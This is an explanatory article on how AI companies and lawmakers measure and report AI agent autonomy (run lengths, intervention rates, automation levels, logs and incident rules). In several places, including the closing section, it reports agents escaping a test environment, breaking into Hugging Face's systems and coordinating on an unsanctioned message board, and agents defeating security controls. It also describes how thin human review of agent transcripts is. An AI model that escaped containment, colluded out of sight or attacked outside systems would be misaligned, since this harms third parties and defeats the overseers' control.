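# Public Reporting of AI Agent Autonomy Statistics

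## What agent autonomy statistics are and who holds them

Agent autonomy statistics are aggregate figures on how independently AI agents work in actual use. The main ones are run length (how long an agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is stopped), intervention rate (how often people interrupt, correct or stop an agent) and action volume (how many actions agents take in a given period). Companies that build and run agents can calculate these figures from records their software produces, but hardly anyone else can. Researchers, advocacy groups and legislators have proposed ways to open some of this information to outsiders, but they disagree about who should see it and whether companies should have to share it.

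### Agents and their logs

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending a message or making a purchase. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of how people use its agents, adopts a similar definition and notes that the field has not settled on one. An agent is built around a model, which reads and writes text. Software called the scaffold gives the model tools and a memory, and runs a loop in which the model requests a tool, the scaffold runs it and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. Each use of a tool is a tool call, the usual unit for counting what an agent has done.

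*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goal autonomy, the choice of what to achieve, which stays with the user, from solution autonomy, the choice of how to achieve it, which the agent has. Autonomy statistics attempt to measure solution autonomy and how closely people monitor the agent while it exercises it. The results depend on the user as well as the model. The same software will produce very different figures for a user who approves every command and one who approves everything in advance, so tests before release cannot provide these statistics.

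Agent autonomy statistics are compiled from activity logs, each a detailed record of one agent's inputs, outputs and actions. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of such logs and classifies what they can contain. A log may include the inputs and results of each operation, timestamps, costs, any plans or reasons the agent gave, and the permissions it acted under. It may cover a whole run, a single call to a model or tool, or the messages between agents.

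Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, shows what a commercial log contains. When a user enters a prompt, the program records its length but, by default, not its text. It then logs each call to the model, each tool that finishes running (with its name, duration and whether it succeeded) and each decision to allow or refuse a tool. A shared identifier links these entries to the prompt that triggered them.

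The permission entries matter most for autonomy because they show whether each decision came from a person or a standing setting. But the labels are applied differently in different kinds of session. When a programmer working interactively answers "yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code logs that answer as the user's decision and attributes later calls under the same rule to a setting. In non-interactive sessions, it attributes the later calls to the user too. A total of human approvals across both kinds of session would therefore mix direct answers with calls allowed by a standing rule. Wang and colleagues make the general point that records with the same structure can have different meanings.

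### One session, several answers

In a hypothetical session, a programmer at a bank asks an agent to repair a faulty payments program. The agent works for 2 minutes, then asks a question. The programmer answers, and the agent works for another 30 minutes, until the programmer notices it editing the wrong files and stops it. The programmer gives it new instructions, and it finishes in 8 minutes. During the session, the agent makes 120 tool calls and twice asks for and gets permission to run a command.

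A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops. The median turn is 8 minutes, the mean is a little over 13 and the longest is 30. The median describes an ordinary turn reasonably well, but the longest turn took up three quarters of the agent's working time and was the one that went wrong. It would have lasted even longer if the programmer had been at lunch.

The intervention rate is more slippery, because the single interruption can go over several denominators.

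| Interruptions counted per | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | 1 in 3 | 33% |
| Tool call | 1 in 120 | 0.8% |
| Session | 1 in 1 | 100% |
| Hour of agent work | 1 in 40 minutes | 1.5 per hour |

A company could truthfully report any of these rows. A rate of 33% suggests that the user supervises the agent closely, while 0.8% suggests almost no supervision. The choice of row also affects trends. If next year's version makes 1,200 tool calls over the same three turns and the programmer again interrupts once, the rate per turn stays at 33%, but the rate per tool call falls from 0.8% to 0.08% even though the programmer's behavior hasn't changed.

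Companies must also decide whether approvals count as interventions. If they do, people intervened three times, or in 2.5% of tool calls. If they do not, the figures leave out a person who checked two commands before they ran. Companies must also choose whether to include time the agent spends waiting for permission, since an agent that waits ten minutes for a click is not working independently during that time. Readers cannot compare two companies' rates without knowing how each made these choices.

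### Logs, statistics and incident reports

The log of that session might contain file names, commands and pieces of the bank's code, none of which appear in the statistics. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for running scientific computations with AI agents, which separates these two kinds of data. The platform always collects metrics such as the number of sessions and the duration of tool calls. It collects traces, which contain the text of prompts and the arguments passed to tools, only from users who have opted in. If it cannot read a user's setting, it collects no traces from that user.

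A company that keeps only its metrics and discards its logs can publish only the statistics it thought to compute beforehand. In the invented session, the running total of work time would be 40 minutes, and nobody could recover the 8-minute median from it or discover that the longest turn ended in an interruption. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes the EU AI Act's logging requirements for high-risk systems, but a requirement to keep logs does not oblige a company to publish numbers drawn from them.

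An incident report starts from a single harmful or unauthorised event. If the bank's agent had deleted customer records in its 29th minute, the report would cover the deletion and the parties involved, but probably not the tool calls that went as expected. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, identifies who used the system, who put it on the market and who supplied the component that failed in each incident. Such work can show who was involved in incidents. Measuring how often incidents happen also requires a statistic on routine use called exposure, which is the amount of activity in which an incident could have occurred.

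### Who sees what

Several organisations may be involved in the programmer's use of the agent. A developer trained the model, and a product maker built the scaffold and sells the finished agent. The bank is the deployer, which runs the agent for its staff, and the programmer is the user. One company can fill more than one of these roles. An AI company that uses its own agents for its own work, which is called internal deployment, fills all of them. The terms also vary. As Reed and colleagues point out, the AI Act calls the developer of a system its "provider" and uses "deployer" for the party they call the user, so a reporting duty on "deployers" could fall on different companies in different texts.

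The developer sees many agents but only part of what each one does. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), a company that hosts a model for customers can observe the input, output, time and account for each call, but not the agent's tools, the software that runs it or its effects on the outside world. Anthropic reports the same difficulty. It can follow a session from start to finish in Claude Code, its own product. When other companies' software calls its models, it can examine individual tool calls but has no reliable way to join them into sessions, and it cannot see whether a person reviews the work afterwards. If the bank had bought its agent from such a company, the developer could count the 120 tool calls but could not reliably tell that they made up three turns, so it could not report the 8-minute median or the 33%.

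The product maker designs the log, which determines what can be counted later, but it does not necessarily receive the records. Claude Code can export its records to a collector that the customer chooses. Anthropic's documentation for Cowork, another of its agents, describes a similar arrangement in which the customer's administrators decide whether the records include prompts and responses or only metadata. A customer such as a bank may therefore hold the fullest account of its own agents' work but have no records of other organizations' agents.

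Users know best what they wanted the agent to do, but many would like a better view of what it did. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that 57.9% of survey respondents wanted persistent information or audit logs. Six interviewees did not consider agents transparent, four did, and three gave a qualified answer.

People and organisations affected by an agent's actions may not be able to tell whose agent it is. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and began to reconstruct it, while OpenAI separately discovered anomalous activity in one of its evaluations. According to Chocron and colleagues, Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the source from the attack traffic, and the two events were connected only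 when the companies' investigations met.

When agents work together, the chain also includes the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes this operator responsible for keeping the agents' records coherent. Since no single party has complete data, market-wide statistics would have to combine reports from several points in the chain, which risks double counting. If the developer, the product maker and the bank each reported the invented session, its 120 tool calls would be counted as 360.

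### From visibility to statistics

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) introduced much of this debate's vocabulary in *Visibility into AI Agents*. They defined visibility as information about who uses AI agents, and where, how and why. They worried that an agent with no person in the loop may take several consequential steps before anyone notices, and that some harms may become apparent only in aggregate, as when many companies use agents to hire staff and a bias becomes entrenched. They assessed three kinds of measure for increasing visibility, each of which can be more or less intrusive.

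Agent identifiers mark an output or a request as the work of an agent. The most basic ones show the other party only that an agent is involved. More detailed ones identify the particular agent and attach a card listing details such as its underlying system, tools, permissions and goals, and possibly its user's identity.

In real-time monitoring, a deployer or tool provider checks an agent's activity as it happens and intervenes if, for instance, the agent exceeds a usage cap. This does not require anyone to store a log, which matters to business customers who want their data kept confidential. However, it can catch only what software can recognise immediately. A more ambitious form would combine signals from many agents to detect collusion among them.

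Activity logs can record everything an agent does, or only brief summaries or samples. More detailed logs are more useful to investigators and researchers, but they cost the deployer more and expose more about users. Chan and colleagues also thought that tracing delayed harms might require keeping logs long after the agent had stopped running.

The paper says little about statistics. It suggests in one sentence that summaries based on identifiers could inform governments and the public about how far agents operate in high-risk settings. It later describes three levels of access to data, of which the first is the least revealing: aggregated data, records with identities removed, and records with identities attached. It mentions running time as a detail that logs might include and as a possible reason to limit how long some agents operate. The paper proposes logs and other forms of visibility,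 but no regular series of figures or reporting timetable, and it does not advocate implementing the measures it describes immediately.

The case for going further rests partly on scale. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) treats the use of agents as a principal-agent problem, the economist's term for delegating work to someone who knows more about it than you do. Monitoring is a standard remedy, but Kolt doubts that its usual form will work for systems that act at superhuman speed and scale. If people cannot read the logs, summaries may be the only part of the record that outsiders can use.

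### Two choices, four positions

Disclosure proposals differ on whether companies must report or may choose to, and on whether the figures go to the public or stay confidential with a government body or another trusted intermediary. Three related proposals in the United States combine these choices differently. The U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd, provides for voluntary disclosure of workforce data by companies that develop or use AI. A bipartisan bill of November 2025 would instead require major companies to report AI's effects on jobs publicly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies to Publicly Report AI Job Loss Under Bipartisan Bill* (2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposes in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) that developers be required to file confidential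 quarterly reports with the federal government on how far they have automated their own AI research. The bills concern jobs and ARI's plan concerns AI research, so none of them provides for reporting how independently agents work across the economy.

There are four main positions on the public reporting of AI agent autonomy statistics. Advocates of mandatory public statistics want the law to make companies publish standard figures that anyone can compare. Those who favour confidential reporting also want a legal duty, but would have companies send the figures to a government body that does not publish each company's results. Supporters of voluntary reporting would let companies choose what to disclose and how to measure it. Sceptics of routine autonomy statistics doubt that numbers such as run length track risk closely enough to justify any regular reporting system.

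## What AI companies already publish about their agents

All four positions rely on figures that AI companies have released voluntarily, and most of these figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic has published statistics on its customers' agents and on the agents its own staff use. OpenAI has published two detailed accounts of agents working in its own research organisation.

### Anthropic's study of agents in use

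The most detailed figures on customers come from the study Anthropic published in February 2026. It uses complete sessions from the company's coding product, Claude Code, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which thousands of customers use to connect their software to Anthropic's models. Anthropic cannot link the API calls into sessions, so the figures on run length and interruptions cover only Claude Code, while those on risk and safeguards describe individual actions.

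Anthropic measured run length for each turn. The median was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months, and almost every percentile below the 99th was similarly steady. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell to about 42 minutes.

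Anthropic thinks new users explain part of the decline, since the number of people using Claude Code doubled between January and mid-February. The 99.9th percentile can fall without anyone changing how they work. If 1,000 turns in a million last longer than 45 minutes, the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. If new users then add a million short turns, those 1,000 long turns make up 0.05% of the total instead of 0.1%, and the percentile drops. Anthropic also suggests that people returned to more tightly defined work after spending the holidays on hobby projects.

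Another weakness of elapsed time as a measure of autonomy is that it falls when a model runs faster or an agent splits its work among subagents running at once. Anthropic had recently released a mode of Opus 4.6 that produces output 2.5 times as fast. In that mode, a 45-minute turn spent entirely on producing output would take 18 minutes, even though the user had delegated the same work.

The rise up to January was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models cannot fully explain the rise, and that existing models could handle more independence than users give them, a gap it calls a deployment overhang. Its own staff's experience also supports this. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the smoothness is weaker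 evidence than it seems, because people may take weeks to try a new model on harder work, which would make the rise gradual even if capability jumped.

Readers also cannot measure the overhang by comparing these turns with tests of what models can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That figure is the time a human would need, whereas turn length is the time the agent takes. A five-hour job that an agent finished in 40 minutes would count as five hours in METR's statistic and 40 minutes in Anthropic's, even if the user had given the agent all the independence it could handle. Anthropic warns that the two measures are not directly comparable.

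The study also found that experienced users approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt more. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners check each action before it happens and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent proceed and step in when something needs correcting.

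There are other possible explanations. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks. It also notes that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people adjusting the product to suit them. The comparisons also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

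People sometimes interrupt an agent that has done nothing wrong. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In 17% of cases Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Claude Code also stops itself, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of such stops). On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. An intervention rate that counts only human interruptions would miss these stops, even though each one returns the decision to a person.

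Anthropic used Claude to classify each API call. Claude received the call with its context, including the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. It estimated how complex the task was, whether a person was involved and what safeguards applied, and scored the call's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 meant that a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 that it could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy meant that the agent appeared to be following explicit instructions, and high autonomy that it was operating independently.

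Anthropic grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Routine checks of a computer system's health scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. A long-running agent that only monitors a system may therefore rank as highly autonomous and almost harmless. The company treats the scores as comparisons between actions, not as absolute measurements.

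By these estimates, 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of calls, but this figure is probably too high because the classifier sometimes marked calls as having human involvement when they had none. Irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to make up 0.8% of the sample, or about 8,000 actions. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones such as writing a compiler.

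These percentages are shares of calls, so a coding agent that makes 500 calls to repair a program counts 100 times as much as a booking agent that makes five. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sample. Anthropic also could not separate real work from tests. One of the riskiest groups of calls involved planting hidden code to steal access keys, and the company believes that many such calls were security evaluations. Its other stated limits are that the data cover one developer's models over a few months, that privacy constraints kept staff from reading the underlying records, and that the results exclude groups with too few calls or customers.

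Anthropic planned to extend the analysis over time. In its closest follow-up, it examined about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It used them to study a different question, whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, first published in June 2026, cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could handle at least 16 hours of work, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. That is more than three times the figure for Opus 4.5, so the run lengths from January may be a poor guide to agents at the end of 2026.

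### How much customers hand over

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, covers a wider range of activity, including ordinary chat. It separates automation from augmentation by how the user and Claude divide the work. In automation, the user hands over a whole task, or passes results such as error messages back until Claude gets it right. In augmentation, the user and Claude refine something together, or the user asks Claude to explain a subject or check the user's work. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that Anthropic found automation increasingly common in data up to August 2025.

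Automation in this sense differs from an agent's autonomy. A request to translate a paragraph counts as automation if the user takes the result and leaves, even though the model used no tools and finished in seconds. A session in which a programmer redirects an agent between several half-hour turns could count as augmentation. A change in the automation share therefore may not reflect a change in how independently agents work.

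Two editions in 2026 made the index more relevant to agents. In January, Anthropic (2026) introduced measures it calls primitives, produced by asking Claude set questions about anonymised transcripts from November 2025. One measures how much autonomy people give Claude. The others cover the skills involved, the complexity of the task, whether Claude succeeded, and whether the purpose was work, education or personal use. In June, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. That edition has monthly data on chat, the company's Cowork agent and its API, and classifies what each conversation produced.

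Anthropic cites a 2025 analysis by Yang and colleagues of usage data from Perplexity, an AI search company, which found that tasks related to productivity and learning dominated. A breakdown by purpose shows what people delegate, but not how independently an agent works, such as how long it runs or how often anyone steps in.

### Anthropic's internal agents

An AI company can see much more of what its own agents do, because it controls the model, the software and the workplace. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out three kinds of internal figures: how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents' actions, and how it divides its computing power.

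About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time in August, according to figures collected in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026). The report also cites an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If the 30,000 included waiting sessions in that proportion, only about 6,000 agents would be active at once.

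Anthropic also reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" refers to a level on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy).

| Automation level | How people and AI divide the work | Share of Anthropic's work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | People work without AI or give it a smaller role | Under 10% |
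| AL3, "AI collaborates" | AI does large parts under close direction; people make decisions and join the parts together | Over 64% |
| AL4, "AI leads" | AI does most of a task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | 26% |
| AL5 | AI works without human involvement | None measured |

The share for AL3 comes from subtraction, since Anthropic reported only that over 90% of work was at AL3 or above.

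According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, including 378 at the most specific level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the automation levels. The finding that Claude leads 26% of internal AI R&D work is therefore based on a model's judgment of the categorized tasks, whereas the turn lengths in the February study were measured by timing.

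The scale may also make the change since February look more abrupt than it was. A task counts as AI-led only once it moves from AL3 to AL4, so a gradual change across many similar tasks can produce a sudden rise in the AI-led share. Since most of the work is now at AL3, that share could rise quickly again.

Pistillo and colleagues worry that the total doesn't show where automation is concentrated. Suppose a company has four research projects of equal size. AI might lead a quarter of the tasks in each project, or every task in one project and none in the others. The company would report 25% either way, but AI would lead an entire line of research only in the second case. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report automation levels for each category of task and to identify any line of research in which AI leads every task.

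Human approval at AL4 may also involve less scrutiny than it seems to. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the definition requires a person to supervise, correct and approve the AI's output, but not to understand it.

Anthropic's oversight figures give a rough indication of how much its agents do. IT之家 reports that the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026, and that its safeguards blocked about one in 47,000 before the agent could act. A later check flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff reviewed about 50 of those. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from the company's flagging rate that its agents produced roughly 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so staff reviewed at most one in a million. These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

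The figures on computing power cover one week, 13 to 20 July. Anthropic cautions that safety research often needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share of computing power that goes to safety does not show the company's overall effort on it.

### OpenAI's internal agents

OpenAI mainly reports how much its researchers use agents and how often the agents succeed. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) introduced the agent-workday, defined as eight hours of agent runtime. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, that ratio had been below 1. OpenAI updated its figures in a second *Research acceleration* post (2026) on 18 November, by which time the ratio had reached 5.7, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

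An agent-workday measures time rather than output, so an hour an agent spends on a failed approach counts as much as an hour spent solving the problem. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that September's 3.1 agent-workdays equal 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, added up across all the agents and subagents running in parallel. The November figure is 45.6 hours, equivalent to slightly fewer than two agents running day and night for each person at work.

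Spending rose steeply as well. By mid-August, the median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's API prices, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. Simon Willison, a software developer, described OpenAI's chart as showing the median rise from about $50 in April to $150 in June, then climb sharply from late July. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the top researchers were using up to $23,000 a day in November. Dollar figures also depend on prices, so if OpenAI halved what it charges for a model, the same work would show up as half the spending.

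OpenAI also classified the output of its researchers' agents using an Epoch AI list of research activities, which ranges from deciding what to work on to communicating results. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning still made up a very small fraction. The rise in agent hours therefore does not mean agents had begun to choose the direction of research.

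OpenAI has also published figures on how often researchers had to intervene. It used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the latest six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The analysis excludes tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may include some of the work that is hardest for people to check.

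The November results varied widely by type of work. Agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help, according to Udinmwen, and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs. They failed at 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference, the process of running a trained model. The overall rate would be a poor guide to whether to leave an agent alone with any one of these jobs.

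OpenAI is cautious about interpreting its numbers. The amount of code that researchers produce is easy to count, for example, but its relationship to research progress is uncertain. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown, so agents may not account for all of the increase.

### Different measures and irregular reports

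Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures are hard to compare even when they seem to measure the same thing. If Anthropic's 30,000 agents really worked around the clock, they would produce 90,000 agent-workdays every day. Converting that into a ratio like OpenAI's would require the number of people doing research and engineering at Anthropic. OpenAI gives the ratio but not the total hours or the number of researchers.

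The companies' intervention rates also have different denominators. Anthropic counts interruptions per turn among its customers and interventions per session among its staff, while OpenAI reports the share of successful tasks with at least one intervention. If a researcher steps in three times during a long, successful task, OpenAI counts one task with an intervention, while Anthropic's internal measure counts three interventions.

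Anthropic and OpenAI have both used Epoch AI's list of research activities, but Pistillo and colleagues note that they report different statistics with it. Anthropic reports automation levels only for its work as a whole. OpenAI reports success rates for each category of task, but no automation levels. Neither company's figures show how independently agents perform each kind of work.

The closest thing to a common measure is the share of new code that AI writes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report 75% or more, according to Bodkin and colleagues. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported Anthropic's share from the June figures. By November that share had passed 90%, so it has little room left to rise. The measure also doesn't show how closely people supervise the work, so it could stay at 90% even if they stopped checking the code altogether.

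Bodkin and colleagues also point out that neither company measures whether its staff understand the work that agents produce, and that neither has proposed a level at which any of these figures would trigger a limit. Outside scrutiny has also been incomplete. METR saw internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

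The companies also decide when to report. OpenAI published its two posts about ten weeks apart and says it will continue, but it has set no timetable and expects its approach to change as its measurements improve. Anthropic described its September figures as a snapshot, although it plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor such measurements. The Economic Index comes closest to a regular series, with editions in January and June 2026. But Anthropic changed its sampling and introduced a new classifier in June, so a difference between the two editions could come from the new methods as well as changes in how people use Claude.

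## What current and proposed laws require companies to report

Neither California's frontier AI law nor the EU AI Act requires companies to report how long their agents run, how often people intervene or how many actions the agents take. Both laws require documents about risk and reports of serious incidents, and the EU law also requires some companies to keep logs. Incident rules similar to California's will take effect in New York and Illinois in 2027. The nearest thing to an official proposal for autonomy statistics comes from a California state agency, and it covers only agents' work on AI research inside AI companies.

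### California's SB 53

Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, summarises as incidents that injure 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage.

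*California SB 53* (2025) gives companies a lot of discretion in meeting its duties, although the California Legislature's findings at the start call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" by frontier developers, which could also describe public statistics.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, including risk from its internal use of its models. The framework only has to describe the developer's methods, so a company could write that staff review suspicious activity by its agents without disclosing how much they review. The number of flagged transcripts that Anthropic's staff read each week is public only because Anthropic chose to publish it.

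Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. The report gives the model's intended uses, restrictions on its use and similar facts, and large developers add summaries of their risk assessments. It can include almost no usage statistics, because customers have barely begun to use the model. Reports published only at release would have missed most of the gradual rise in Claude Code's longest turns.

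The requirement closest to reporting autonomy statistics covers internal deployment. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its own. The state therefore already has a regular, confidential channel for information about AI companies' internal agents. But the law does not specify which figures, if any, the summary should contain, so a company with 100 internal agents and one with 30,000 could send the same summary.

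Pistillo and colleagues suggest that policymakers clarify that existing risk assessment and transparency duties apply when companies hand over AI research to agents. The reports California already receives might then include automation levels.

The last duty is to report critical safety incidents. Companies have 15 days in ordinary cases and 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must also produce a yearly, anonymised public summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary won't show how much work agents did, so readers won't be able to calculate the rate of incidents. If incidents rose from three to six in a year while agents did four times as much work, the rate would have halved, but readers would see only that the number of incidents had doubled.

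California's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state's lawmakers, describes the law's requirements as largely about capabilities, intended uses, risks and safety incidents. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that early transparency mandates generally also do not focus on indicators of how far AI research is automated. Evidence of that automation therefore depends on what companies volunteer.

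SB 53 also applies only to companies that train frontier models. It does not require the bank in the earlier example to report anything to the state, even if the bank keeps complete records of its agent's work.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the beginning of 2027. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) compare the two laws' incident rules with California's and find that both shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition of an incident. New York also requires safety documents like California's. Because incident reports cover rare events, they provide no information about ordinary use, even when companies file them sooner.

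### California's proposal on automation levels

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that had worked, alone and together, to defeat the security controls AI companies had placed on them. The state's Government Operations Agency delivered its recommendations in November.

Most of the proposed measures concern control of AI systems. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout development and deployment, and be able to order emergency shutdowns. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

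Pistillo and colleagues write that the agency recommended requiring companies to report something similar to the automation levels that Anthropic already publishes. A duty modelled on Anthropic's figures would have each company report numbers showing how its research divides between people and AI. The governor's announcement uses a looser phrase, "transparency into automated AI R&D and RSI" (RSI is recursive self-improvement), which a company might satisfy with a written account of how it uses agents.

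The word "similar" also leaves the hard choices to whoever drafts the bill. If every company had its own model grade its research, as Anthropic did, two companies could report the same percentage even if their workplaces were quite different. The drafters would also have to decide whether companies report one total or, as Pistillo and colleagues want, a level for each category of task, and whether the public sees the results.

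Even a strict version would cover only a small part of the subject. Automation levels describe how a company does its own research. They don't show how long agents run or how many times people intervene, and they exclude all agents that work for customers.

The proposal has a reasonable chance of becoming a bill soon. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). AVERI, a non-profit that works on outside auditing of AI companies, wants Newsom to act sooner, through a special session or his existing powers. Two laws that Newsom signed in September would help the state check what companies report. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors.

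### Logs and model reports under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring the data needed for autonomy statistics, because it requires high-risk systems to keep logs. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. Screening job applicants and assessing a person's creditworthiness both count, for example. High-risk systems must automatically record events throughout their life to help people spot risks and monitor how the systems operate. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

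An employer whose agent shortlists applicants might therefore hold records that show how often a recruiter overruled the agent. The logging rules do not require the employer to calculate that rate or send it to anyone. A national authority can obtain logs from the provider by reasoned request, but those logs cover only one system, and the authority must analyse them itself.

The Act requires logs to show something like run length, the start and end of each use, only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Most agents do other work. Software engineering, which figured heavily in Anthropic's February study, is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

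The six-month minimum would make a yearly statistic hard to check. If a company deleted each log after six months and published its figures for a calendar year the following January, an auditor who arrived that month would find almost no logs from before July.

Under the Act's original timetable, most of these duties would apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The proposal did not change what the logging rules require.

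Providers of high-risk systems must also carry out post-market monitoring, collecting and analysing data on how a system performs once customers are using it. A careful provider might well include interventions in this data. The provider keeps the results in its own files, which are open to the authorities but not to the public.

Separate rules have applied since August 2025 to the developers of general-purpose models, on which most agents run. When the Commission decides whether such a model poses a systemic risk, it can consider the model's level of autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of registered users. The Act uses autonomy and scale of use to classify models but sets no timetable for reporting them.

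The Commission published the Code of Practice for general-purpose models in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter also agree to send a report on each of their most capable models to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers. The report should describe past and expected uses of the model, including any part it plays in developing other models. A company could include automation levels or agent-workdays in that section, but it could also describe these uses without giving any numbers. It does not have to publish the full report. The EU requires online platforms to publish regular statistics under the Digital Services Act, but it has no equivalent requirement for AI agents.

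### The Hugging Face attack and the definition of an incident

Incident reporting is the only part of these laws that deals directly with what an agent did. Events in 2026 tested how much of that behavior the reports capture.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, METR investigated and found that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack.

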